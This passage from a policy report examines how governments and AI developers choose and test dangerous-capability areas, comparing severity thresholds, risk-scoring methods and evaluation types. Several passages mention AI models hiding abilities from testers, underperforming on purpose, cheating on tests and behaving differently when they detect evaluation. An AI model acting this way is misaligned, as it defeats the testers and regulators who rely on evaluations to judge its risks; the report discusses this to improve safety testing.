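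The seven criteria should not all have the same effect. An area with no believable route to serious harm should be left off the list, however easy it is to test. If the only problem is that nobody has built a test yet, or that the ability looks several years away, the area should go on the watch list. The cost of preparation is more useful for deciding what a developer must do after a positive result than for choosing areas, since nobody knows whether a cheap safeguard will work until someone has tried to defeat it.

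### How much damage is enough

The word "severe" stands for very different amounts of damage.

| Source | Damage that counts |
|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident |
| OpenAI, governance framework | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident |
| Anthropic's proposal | In line with SB 53 |
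| Karnofsky | A substantial likelihood of more than $10 billion in total damage, or a nontrivial likelihood of more than $100 billion |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |
| EU Code | No figure |

OpenAI uses two of these floors. It wrote its governance framework to satisfy California's law and the EU Code, while its Preparedness Framework reflects the company's own view of the most serious risks. An attack that killed 500 people would be well above the legal floor but well below the one in the Preparedness Framework.

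Karnofsky pairs each sum with a likelihood, which lets a less probable disaster qualify if it would be worse. If, for illustration, "substantial" meant 10% and "nontrivial" meant 1%, both conditions would imply an expected loss of $1 billion. His figures rest on the principle that safeguards should prevent more damage than they cost, including the cost of delaying useful products, so a small harm seldom justifies holding back a model that millions of people would use.

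OpenAI defends its high floor by arguing that the gravest risks should get attention in proportion to their size. The argument for a low floor is that nobody can estimate such damage precisely. A forecast of $10 billion could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, so a high floor may exclude an area because of a guess. Governments are also held responsible for disasters that kill hundreds. A government that adopted OpenAI's higher figures would cover fewer risks than California already requires large developers to assess, so California's floor is better for deciding what goes on a public list. The higher figures can help decide which areas deserve the most work.

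California's wording also has a gap, because the harm must come from a single incident. If criminals used a model to steal $2,000 from each of a million people, a total of $2 billion, a court might treat this as a million small incidents. Anyone who wants the list to cover total harm would have to drop the single-incident condition and specify the period over which to add up losses.

### Three criteria that can exclude real dangers

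One reason to require that every area be measurable is that without a test, the developer has nothing to run and the government has nothing to act on. Vague entries can also be falsely reassuring, because a developer can choose an easy test and announce that the model is safe. Karnofsky objected to phrases such as "meaningfully improved assistance" because they leave so much room for interpretation.

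Some dangers may be unmeasured only because nobody has paid for a test, while others are inherently hard to measure. A model that hides its abilities from testers, for example, is dangerous and hard to catch for the same reason. Developers who sign the EU Code accept a precautionary principle where scientific data are too poor to assess a risk fully, and agree to consider trends in research and adoption. They must always assess loss of control, although OpenAI still describes most of its tiers for that risk as exploratory.

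OpenAI's research categories offer a partial solution, because they can affect a release without having thresholds. If OpenAI suspects that a model is underperforming on purpose, its testers can look for a way to overcome this or assume a cautious upper limit on what the model can do. OpenAI may also require evidence of safeguards against misbehavior by a model that reaches High in any tracked category. An area that fails only the measurement criterion should get similar treatment, along with a deadline for trying to build a test.

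The "net new" criterion has a different problem, because its result depends on what help is already available. Suppose a company releases a model that anyone can download and that gives novices real help with a biological weapon. If testers compare the next model with what is now available, the same help no longer counts as new. A reasonable argument for accepting that result is that refusing help people can get elsewhere inconveniences honest scientists and may protect nobody. The objection is that one careless release would then take the danger off everyone's list, even though hospitals and vaccine makers would be no better prepared.

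OpenAI uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline, so a danger stays on its list even if models available today already pose it. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own safeguards, but only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, if it announces the change, and if it remains more protective than the other developer. Treating the two decisions separately is sensible, because what is available today may change which safeguards are worth having but shouldn't determine whether developers test for the danger.

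The EU Code's essential characteristics tie a risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Read literally, this means a risk could come off the list as ordinary models gained the same capabilities, although the Code's four specified risks stay on it regardless.

Finally, sudden or irreversible harms get preference because a test before release is most useful when later action would be too late. If damage builds slowly and people can repair it, a government can watch how the model is used and step in later, with real evidence instead of a forecast.

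Slow harms can also become permanent before anyone can correct them. Suppose a harm becomes permanent after 24 months, the first clear evidence appears after 18, and a remedy takes another 12. The remedy arrives six months too late. OpenAI's wording can cover such cases, since an irremediable harm need not be instantaneous. The company tracks AI self-improvement partly because a rapid acceleration in AI's abilities could be hard to follow and impossible to correct. The EU Code can cover slow harms more easily, because it treats speed and irreversibility as factors that strengthen the case for including a risk, not as requirements. A list-maker can avoid a bias toward sudden harms by adding the time needed to notice a harm to the time needed to correct it, and comparing the total with the time left before the damage becomes permanent.

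### Whether to include persuasion

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list in April 2025 because the risks did not meet its definition of severe harm. It also thought many of the problems needed solutions across society, such as technical standards and state laws that help people trace the source of online content. It kept its ban on using its products for political campaigning and continued to investigate influence operations, which are covert, organised attempts to shift public opinion.

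Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) did the opposite and added a capability level for harmful manipulation. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the company's concern about models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings. The level is still in version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026. The EU Code also requires developers to assess manipulation aimed at large populations or important decision-makers.

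The Code has also led OpenAI to return to the subject of manipulation. OpenAI's governance framework covers the Code's four risks and sets tiers for all of them except manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and argues that monitoring after release often works better than testing a model beforehand. There is good reason to think so, because a persuasive message that is harmless in an advertisement may be harmful when a thousand false accounts repeat it, and testing the model alone can't show which way a message will be used.

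A developer can monitor for influence operations only on systems it controls, so it cannot see how people use a model they have downloaded and run themselves. Even on its own systems, it may not discover a campaign until after the election. Elections are rarely rerun on the grounds that some voters were misled, so manipulation can meet the criterion of irreversible harm even if the campaign was slow.

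Measurement is less of an obstacle than it once was. Google DeepMind (2026) describes an experiment that records participants' attitudes and then randomly assigns them to one of three conditions: no AI, an AI not explicitly told to steer them, or an AI explicitly told to do so. The researchers then measure attitudes again and look for changes in behaviour. This is much closer to the real danger than the test in xAI's model card, in which one AI model tries to trick another into saying a codeword within 15 turns. Neither test shows whether a change produced in a study would last until polling day or survive an opponent's campaign.

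Karnofsky's version of the area would make that gap easier to deal with. He proposes measuring how much persuasion a professional campaign gets per dollar, for example in changed votes. In an invented example, if a campaign now paid $100 per changed vote and a model cut the price to $10, a budget of $10 million would change a million votes instead of 100,000. A model could therefore alter elections by making persuasion cheaper, even if it were no more persuasive than a skilled human.

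The remaining disagreement is about severity. A stolen election may involve no deaths or property damage, so persuasion doesn't meet a severity floor defined only by those harms. Karnofsky's floor includes persuasion because he also counts harms to society that are harder to quantify but plausibly as large. A government that regards a manipulated national election as a catastrophe should say so in its definition and list a narrow area, such as covertly changing votes at much lower cost. If it counts only deaths and property damage, it should leave persuasion out and rely on monitoring, accepting that monitoring won't work for models people run themselves.

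### Whether to include nuclear and radiological weapons

People agree that a nuclear explosion would be severe enough, but they dispute whether a model could make one more likely and whether a developer could find out if it did.

xAI tested Grok 4's knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity but not its nuclear or radiological capabilities. It gives several reasons. Governments restrict the relevant information, so models are less likely to have learned it in training. International monitoring and controls make nuclear material hard to obtain. Grok 4's instructions also tell it to refuse requests for help with such weapons. The company concluded that it did not currently expect AI models to improve the development of these weapons meaningfully.

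OpenAI makes similar points about secret information and scarce material but reaches a different conclusion. It moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to its research categories in 2025 because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It still tests whether its models refuse dangerous requests on the subject, and it prioritizes research on nuclear capabilities because the potential harm is so large. Its governance framework names all four kinds of CBRN threat, but the descriptions of the two higher tiers mention only biological and chemical ones. Google DeepMind and the EU Code keep all four in one entry, while Anthropic's proposal covers only biological weapons.

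xAI's argument is strongest for a small group starting from nothing. It is weaker for a state that already has material and equipment but lacks some expertise, or wants to hide what it is doing. OpenAI's definition covers that case, since it includes significantly speeding up the development of a nuclear threat while remaining undetected. The point about training data also loses force as models improve, because a model that reasons well in physics may work out some of what it never read.

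Radiological weapons need a separate entry from nuclear weapons. They are easier to make than a nuclear bomb, because scattering radioactive material does not require a nuclear chain reaction and hospitals and industry use radioactive sources. The damage would usually be far smaller too. Contaminating a city centre might cost more than $1 billion, which would meet California's floor but fall well short of OpenAI's. If both weapons share one entry, a developer could dismiss the radiological danger with arguments that apply mainly to nuclear bombs.

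Whether help with nuclear weapons can be tested depends largely on who does the testing. A private company may have no lawful way to write a realistic test of nuclear weapon design or grade the answers. A government with nuclear laboratories has staff with the necessary clearance and can keep the questions secret. So a company can reasonably put nuclear help on its watch list while a nuclear-armed government puts it on its test list. That government could start with a short classified screening test, which would at least replace xAI's expectation with a test result.

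## How candidates are scored and a final list is drawn up

Drawing up a test list means applying the criteria to many more candidates than the list can hold. The process has six steps: gathering candidates, writing a threat model for each, scoring them, removing overlaps, choosing the final set and publishing the reasons. Researchers have tried most of these steps, usually one at a time and in a single field.

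### Gathering candidates and writing threat models

Incidents, threat models and expert surveys each supply candidates that the others miss. Incidents show what models have already done, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. Threat models can describe harms that have not happened yet, and surveys can catch dangers that the list-maker's own colleagues have overlooked. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) starts from a catalogue that sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into 24 categories. Some of these categories cannot go on a test list. Competition between developers, for example, may lead them to release unsafe models, but it is not a model capability.

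Within one field, researchers can generate candidates more systematically. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) combined types of attacker, target and method, with attackers ranging from hobbyists to the most capable states. They favoured kinds of attack that had been common and removed unrealistic combinations, near duplicates and cases where they expected AI to make little difference, which left nine scenarios. Favouring common attacks makes sense for estimating ransomware losses, because there is plenty of data, but a test list chosen this way risks missing attacks that only AI makes practical, since they don't appear in past records.

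Each remaining candidate needs a threat model. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) begins with a hazard, an event and a consequence, then maps the steps between them. For CBRN weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of a CBRN agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death.

Writing out the steps may show that one candidate can be split into several. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) covers attacks in which one person or a very small group engineers a virus to cause an epidemic. Such an attacker faces three technical barriers: finding a suitable virus, making it, and carrying out the attack without being stopped. A model might lower one barrier but not the others, so each could be a separate candidate with its own test.

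### Scoring by expert panel

In a Delphi study, experts give anonymous ratings with reasons, read what the others wrote, and revise their ratings over several rounds. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and reading the reasons can clear up misunderstandings.

Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. For each risk they knew about, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was over the next five years. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. On average, assuming no new precautions, participants gave catastrophe a probability of 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities, 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 18.0% for concentration of power.

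The order of these three means little, partly because the 95% confidence intervals for dangerous capabilities (16.9% to 26.4%) and concentration of power (12.1% to 24.8%) overlap. The categories themselves also overlap, since a model that helps someone make a biological weapon fits both of the top two. They are also very broad. For example, "weapons and cyberattacks" covers both national programmes for autonomous weapons and lone criminals with ordinary AI tools.

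The percentages may be too high. Participants rated only their own specialities, where they may be unusually worried, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. A panel like this is more useful for finding candidates and exposing disagreements than for deciding which candidate should take the last place on a list.

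### Why risk matrices can reverse the order

A risk matrix is a table with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Assessors give each risk a rank on both scales, often from 1 to 5, and may multiply the two ranks to get a score. Matrices are popular in fields from terrorism analysis to highway construction, but Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found little research that rigorously tested whether they improve decisions.

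The trouble with multiplying is that ranks record order but not distance. Suppose a matrix uses these bands:

| Rank | Likelihood in a year | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.1% | Below 10 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 10 to 100 |
| 3 | 1% to 10% | 100 to 1,000 |
| 4 | 10% to 50% | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 5 | Above 50% | Above 10,000 |

A matrix that multiplies a likelihood rank by a severity rank can put the risk with fewer expected deaths first. A cyberattack with a 40% chance per year of killing 200 people ranks 4 for likelihood and 3 for severity, for a score of 12. An engineered epidemic with a 0.5% chance per year of killing a million people ranks 2 for likelihood and 5 for severity, for a score of 10. The cyberattack scores higher, but its expected toll is 80 deaths a year (0.4 × 200), compared with 5,000 for the epidemic (0.005 × 1,000,000). The epidemic would kill 5,000 times as many people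 as the cyberattack, but its severity rank is only 5/3 as high.

Narrower bands would help here, especially at the top, where one rank covers everything from 10,000 deaths to the whole population, but they would not remove the problem. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* (Rozell, 2015) gives an example with three factors, each scored from 1 to 6 and then labelled low, medium or high. A threat with scores of 3, 3 and 6 is labelled medium, medium and high, so it looks worse than one with three scores of 4, which is labelled medium throughout. Multiplying the original scores reverses that order, giving 54 for the first threat and 64 for the second.

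Risk matrices do worst when the least likely events are also the most harmful. Rozell warns that they can then lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Dangerous AI capabilities often fit this pattern, since epidemics are much rarer than cyberattacks but can do more harm. Rozell recommends a simple numerical model, alongside written descriptions and openly subjective expert judgement.

### Estimating the added harm

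Murray and colleagues estimate expected harm from four numbers: how many people or groups attempt an attack (N), how many attempts each makes in a year (A), the chance that an attempt succeeds (P), and the damage from each success (D). A list-maker needs the difference that AI makes:

**Expected added harm = (N₁ × A₁ × P₁ × D₁) − (N₀ × A₀ × P₀ × D₀)**

The numbers marked 1 apply when attackers have the model, and those marked 0 when they don't. The calculation below is for two invented candidates.

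| | Intrusion, without the model | Intrusion, with the model | Biological attack, without the model | Biological attack, with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People or groups (N) | 200 | 300 | 10 | 20 |
| Attempts each per year (A) | 10 | 20 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of success (P) | 5% | 6% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Damage per success (D) | $1 million | $1 million | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Expected harm per year | $100 million | $360 million | $100 million | $2 billion |

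Without the model, intrusions and biological attacks are each expected to cause $100 million of harm a year. The model adds $260 million to the harm from intrusions and $1.9 billion to the harm from biological attacks, so biological attacks rank first, even though one would still succeed only about once in 50 years. But this ranking depends on the chance that a biological attack succeeds with the model's help, which is very hard to measure. If that chance were 0.15% instead of 1%, the model would add only $200 million, and intrusions would rank first.

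The calculation should leave out the developer's safeguards. Otherwise a developer could keep an area off the list by assuming its safeguards work, and might then never test how dangerous the model would be if they failed.

Righetti applied a longer version of this method, with six factors, to epidemics caused by lone attackers. The scenario assumes that AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points and also helps them plan attacks. Expected deaths then rise from about 2,000 a year to 14,000, with a 90% interval of 1,200 to 305,000 for the higher figure. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records made their own estimates, and their median rose from 2,000 to 8,000. Righetti and this group agreed fairly well on the middle of the range, although the range is very wide.

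Numerical models also take a lot of work. Of the 43 cybersecurity experts whom Murray and colleagues approached, nine agreed to take part. A full set of estimates for a single ransomware scenario required 50 from each expert, each with a range and reasons, and the experts went through two rounds. To save time, the researchers also had a language model simulate five experts. Its probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were sometimes up to 70% lower. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions yet. They published them partly so that other experts could see which numbers they disagreed with, which is much harder when the result is a label like "high risk".

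*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes the methods as based on a small number of publications. Even so, rough numbers can separate candidates whose expected harms differ a hundredfold. For closer cases, a list-maker could rank the candidates by their central estimates and again by their upper estimates, then look harder at any whose rank changes a lot. Some candidates barely fit the formula. Loss of control, for example, has no record of past catastrophes, so the best available score may be a panel's judgement, clearly labelled as one.

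### Choosing a set

Cox (2009) points out in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* that filling the final list with the highest-scoring candidates is inconsistent with choosing the best set when the benefits of different choices are correlated. Test areas are often correlated, as with finding software flaws and exploiting them.

Suppose there are six candidates for four places on the final list. In this example, a candidate's score is the expected added harm that its test would warn about, and two candidates overlap if their tests would warn about some of the same harm.

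| Candidate | Score alone | Overlap | What it adds to the entries above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds software flaws | 10 | None | 10 |
| Turns flaws into attacks | 9 | Shares 8 points with finding flaws | 1 |
| Runs a whole intrusion | 8 | Shares the same 5 points with both areas above | 3 |
| Novice makes a known biological agent | 7 | None | 7 |
| Expert makes a worse one | 6 | Shares 2 points with the novice area | 4 |
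| Makes persuasion cheaper | 4 | None | 4 |

The four highest scores add up to 34, but those four tests together would cover only 21 points of harm (10 + 1 + 3 + 7). Tests for flaws, both biological areas and persuasion would cover 25 points (10 + 7 + 4 + 4), the most that any four can. Persuasion is included despite its lowest score because no other test covers it. The fifth choice would be whole intrusions.

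One way to find such a set is to pick the highest-scoring candidate, recalculate what each of the others would add, and repeat. This can miss the best set in more complicated cases, but a computer can easily check all 125,970 ways to choose 12 areas from 20.

The overlaps are hard to estimate. Testers could run both tests on a range of past models, and scores that rise together would be good evidence of overlap, though the connection might break if a developer later trained a model heavily in one skill. Small errors in the estimates can also change the list. If whole intrusions shared three points with the other cyber areas instead of five, including whole intrusions would add five points, and they would replace either expert biology or persuasion.

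Karnofsky makes the same kind of choice without the arithmetic, dropping a capability when another is likely to give early warning of it. He expects automated AI research to arrive before automated research in fields such as robotics or surveillance, because developers have a strong reason to train models for it, experiments give quick results, and the work needs little physical presence. Listing only AI research saves several tests, but it relies on the abilities arriving in the expected order, and a company that trained a model specifically for robotics could change that order. A dropped area should therefore stay on the watch list, with a quick screening test to check that the early warning still works.

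Near duplicates are sometimes worth keeping. Murray and colleagues kept two ransomware scenarios that differed only in the size of the victim, so that they could compare them and see whether AI would let the same attackers go after larger, better-defended companies.

### How the authors of existing lists chose

Karnofsky gives one of the fuller public accounts. He talked to company teams working on similar commitments, the American and British AI safety institutes, and specialists helping to design tests. He and collaborators from other organisations then made rough estimates of the damage from each credible threat, with and without strong safeguards, and revised the wording through several drafts. He did not publish the estimates, and he calls the result a sketch that further analysis might lengthen or shorten. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial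 interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

When Karnofsky wrote this in December 2024, companies had published thresholds without explaining how they arrived at them. They have improved only a little since. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that nine of 12 companies monitored between two and four areas of risk, and that most did not explain why they had included some and left out others. On explaining exclusions, only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42, a company based in Abu Dhabi, scored above 10%. None of the 12 published probability or severity scores, and none committed to a process for finding new kinds of risk. The reviewers looked only at the frameworks, so some companies may have done more analysis than they published. (One of the reviewers' own organisation, SaferAI, had helped to write G42's framework.)

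Cohere had the lowest overall score in that review, but it did explain why it left out radiological and nuclear risks and self-replication. It said that research on their likelihood is immature and often lacks clear threat models. That is a weak reason for ignoring a severe danger, because better research might show that the danger is real. But because Cohere gave its reason, critics know what they would have to show to change its decision.

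For every serious candidate, including the rejected ones, a published list should give the threat model, the range of the score, any overlap that counted against the candidate, and the evidence that would reverse the decision. Some details of biological or cyber threat models would have to stay secret, but the name of the area and the main reason for the decision could usually be published.

### Who should choose

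Developers know their models best and can change a list quickly. But each entry adds testing costs and may delay the release, so they have a conflict of interest, which numerical scoring doesn't remove. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) warn in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that limits on estimated risk may encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates. The expected harm with the model is four numbers multiplied together, so a developer could greatly understate it without being very optimistic about any one of them. Halving all four would cut it to a sixteenth.

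A government agency doesn't profit from a release and may have access to classified threat information, but outsiders may be unable to check its work. Under the June 2026 executive order, the director of the National Security Agency sets the classified standard for cyber capabilities and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the process can catch mistakes. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, which have secure facilities and don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Agencies would still make the final decision. But the centres rely on government contracts, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the agencies.

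A legislature has the strongest claim to decide which harms the public should not have to risk, but it is poorly placed to decide whether finding flaws and exploiting them need separate tests. Writing such details into a statute would also mean amending it whenever the technology changed. California's legislature avoided this by defining catastrophic harm and leaving developers to write their own frameworks. But a developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its framework, which gives it a reason to promise as little as the law allows.

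The choice is easier to divide among several bodies than to give to one. The legislature could define which harms count and how severe they must be, and an agency could draw up the list and revise it as models change. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate actors to decide how much risk is acceptable, which supports having the agency draw up the list instead of the companies. Developers would supply threat models and test results, since they have the most information. A panel with no financial ties to developers, instead of developers themselves, would score the candidates and publish its estimates, with a classified annex where necessary.

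## How many areas to test, and how deeply

Testers have limited time to divide among the areas on their list. A test can take a team anywhere from days to more than a year, so the kind of test affects the total time needed far more than whether the list has 10 or 15 areas.

### Five kinds of test

Few testers publish their costs. Most of the figures in the table come from METR (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), and AISI's paper *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. METR (2026) draws lessons from a large laboratory trial, and the AISI paper describes tests that AISI ran with the security company Irregular.

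| Kind of test | Time | Cost and people | What a success shows | What a failure leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | Days to run | $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two biology sets | The model has knowledge that the threat requires | Whether better prompts would have brought out the answers |
| Automated agent task | Days to run; one to two weeks with checks and reporting | About $10 an attempt on average, and nearly $100 for some hard tasks | The model can do the task by itself | Whether more attempts or more computing power would have been enough |
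| Expert red-teaming | One to several weeks | Specialists' time; no published price | The model can help a skilled person in that scenario | Other scenarios and other specialists |
| Controlled trial | Eight weeks of sessions; more than a year with preparation | $1.9 million, a team of four and 153 participants | People do better with the model than without it | Whether the trial was big enough, and whether people had learned to use the model well |
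| Limit evaluation | Often weeks | Very high; no published price | The model can do, or help with, something close to the real harm | Routes to the harm that the test did not include |

Question sets take work to write, but a program can then put the whole set to each new model and mark the answers. However, they don't stay useful for long. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, and METR notes that models seem to beat most such sets within months. After that, a high score no longer distinguishes one model from the next. A low score is still some reassurance, because a model that can't answer written questions about a procedure is unlikely to guide a beginner through it.

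In an automated agent task, the model gets tools and a goal that takes many steps to reach. The AI Security Institute often hides a piece of text in a target computer system for the model to find, so that a program can mark the result. At $10 an attempt, 100 tasks with ten attempts each would cost $10,000. Creating good tasks can cost much more than running them. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes a request to the evaluation company EquiStamp for a harder version of a popular hacking test, built on serious, unpublished software flaws. One such flaw can sell for $50,000 to $100,000, so twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million. EquiStamp's chief executive said the company would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

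In expert red-teaming, specialists work directly with the model. They may follow the known steps of one scenario, or pursue an open goal, such as making a lot of money, and see how far they get with its help. A specialist can follow up on a promising but incomplete answer that an automatic marker would score as wrong. But they usually try each scenario only once, so a poor result may be due as much to the specialist's approach as to the model.

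A controlled trial measures uplift directly, by randomly assigning people to work with or without the model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the 153-person trial in the table, which had 39 four-hour laboratory sessions. Only nine participants completed the core sequence of tasks, which made it hard to detect any effect of AI. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, as in this trial, testers would need roughly 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Few trials are that large. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run such studies, and the median study they discussed had 110 participants. Trials of AI also have problems that drug trials mostly avoid. A developer may update the model halfway through, and people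 in the comparison group may already use AI in their everyday software.

Lighter trials can use written tests or coding tasks, which need no laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), ten people without a scientific or technical background took written tests over two months, and 47 people with such backgrounds did coding tasks, usually one each. This kind of study can't show whether the participants could do the physical work.

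Limit evaluations, such as an attack on a defended practice network, come closest to the real harm. In biology, one could be a controlled trial in which novices carry out a harmless version of a whole laboratory workflow. Such a trial can make the harm look easier than it is, because organisers give participants a laboratory, materials and a clear goal, which an attacker would have to obtain. It can also make the harm look harder than it is, because a determined attacker would have longer to learn than the participants do. According to METR, 40% of participants never uploaded an image to the AI models, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped them find the fault.

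### Three ways to clear a model

*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, groups tests by how their results could justify concluding that a model is safe enough.

A relative assessment takes days and compares the new model with earlier ones, mostly using question sets and other automated tests. It can clear the new model if it scores consistently below a model already judged safe. It can also clear the new model if it scores about the same as an earlier one that was safe because of its safeguards, provided the new model will have the same safeguards.

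If the new model is better than its predecessors, testers can run a bottleneck assessment, which takes from a few days to a couple of weeks. They ask experts which step holds attackers back, then test whether the model can help someone complete it. If it can't, the model is safe enough, provided the experts chose the right step, which they may not have. The assessment could also miss an attacker who combines two models, using one for ideas and the other for practical details, when neither model alone would be enough to complete the step.

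A threat simulation runs a large part of the scenario from beginning to end, so testers don't have to guess which step is the bottleneck. Most controlled trials and limit evaluations are threat simulations. The Frontier Model Forum considers such tests too demanding to repeat for every model and suggests running them periodically, then applying the results to other models of similar ability.

### Why a poor result proves so little

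Even a success can mislead testers if the model cheated or remembered the answer from its training. To conclude from a failure that the model is safe, testers have to make several assumptions. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) identifies three for existing models. The first is that testers have thought of every relevant route to the harm. The second is that any model capable of the harm can also do the safe task used in its place, since otherwise a dangerous model could fail the test. The third is that testers have got the model's best performance.

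Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers state and justify these assumptions, and to halt development if the justification is inadequate. They think the assumptions are easier to defend for human misuse than for a model acting on its own, which might find a route no human would consider. This requirement would stop a great deal of work. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that tests in general could not yet rule out a given harmful capability, so few developers could have met the standard. Publishing the assumptions is much easier than justifying them, and would let outsiders see which ones a safety claim depends on.

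Testers who stop too early can badly underestimate a model. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, testers raised the limit on tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes as it works. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the leading models could reliably complete hacking tasks that would take a skilled human roughly two hours. With 50 million, they could reliably complete tasks that would take about 14 hours. Models finished one practice intrusion, which would take an expert about 20 hours, only when they had at least 30 million tokens.

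Higher token limits soon become expensive, because success on AISI's hacking tasks rises by about the same amount each time the limit doubles. If each doubling added five percentage points, going from 30% to 50% would take four doublings, or 16 times as many tokens. AISI is trying to find the point where more computing power stops helping. Until a model's score levels off, testers can report it only as a lower bound. On one set of health questions, every model levelled off within its usual limit, so not every area needs very long runs. Extra computing power seems to help most where a model can check its own work, such as when writing code or testing an attack.

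A low success rate can also be misleading if an attacker can keep trying. Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If each attempt costs $10 and 5% succeed, the cost per success is $200. That would be a trivial expense for a criminal gang that can fail without being noticed and needs to get into a company's network only once.

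Some models also recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. Lawrence Chan, formerly a researcher at METR, told Axios that evaluators then have to work out how such a model would behave outside the test. A shallow test gives them little evidence for this. With more time, they can compare a model's answers across related tasks, train it further on the skill in question, and investigate any score that looks too low for a model of its general ability. The Frontier Model Forum recommends more thorough testing after a jump in scores and also after an unexpectedly low score, which may result from a faulty test or deliberate underperformance.

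### Whether one area can stand in for another

If a model's abilities all rose together, testers could examine two or three areas deeply and infer the rest. Researchers check this by looking for a general factor, roughly a single score for each model that accounts for as much of the variation in test results as possible. Four analyses give very different answers: *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, and *CogBattery* (2026).

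| Analysis | Tests | Models | Variation explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 5 common benchmarks | 19 | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 10 common benchmarks | 156 | 75% |
| Epoch AI | Benchmarks created since 2023 | Those with at least 8 scores | About 50% |
| *CogBattery* | Tasks from human psychology | 54 | 39% |

The share of variation that one factor explains depends heavily on which tests and models the researchers include. Common benchmarks mostly test knowledge, mathematics and coding, which developers work to improve in every new model, while the psychological tasks are more varied. A model from 2019 will also score below one from 2025 on almost any test, so a sample that spans many years makes abilities look more closely linked than they are among models of the same age. When Krakauer divided models by period,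 one factor explained 92% of the variation on four benchmarks for models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% after reasoning models arrived later in 2024. The earlier group had only eight models and the later one four, so the drop could be due to chance.

Even a strong general factor predicts scores on individual tests rather poorly. If it explains 75% of the variation in a test's scores, the typical prediction error is still half what it would be from guessing the average (√(1 − 0.75) = 0.5). If it explains 50%, the error is 71% as large. Such predictions can suggest which areas to test, but a poor mathematics score is not enough to conclude that a model can't help with biological weapons.

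Differences in what models are good at also matter when choosing what to test. Besides the general factor, Epoch AI found a weaker pattern in which some models did well at using computers and carrying out long tasks but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. Most of these were Anthropic's Claude models, so the pattern is called "Claudiness". Epoch AI considers two explanations for the general factor. One underlying ability may improve everything at once, or developers may work on many separate abilities because customers want them all. Both would produce similar benchmark scores, but the Claude pattern is slight evidence for separate abilities. If that is right, a developer could greatly improve one dangerous skill while barely changing the model's general score. Testers should therefore ask what a developer trained its model to do. Asking takes almost no effort, and they may learn more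 from the answer than from another general benchmark.

Models can even get worse at one ability as they improve at another. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 publicly listed models and found a general factor alongside abilities specific to each benchmark. As models got larger, they could improve on one benchmark while doing worse on another. AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on about 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the set of tasks.

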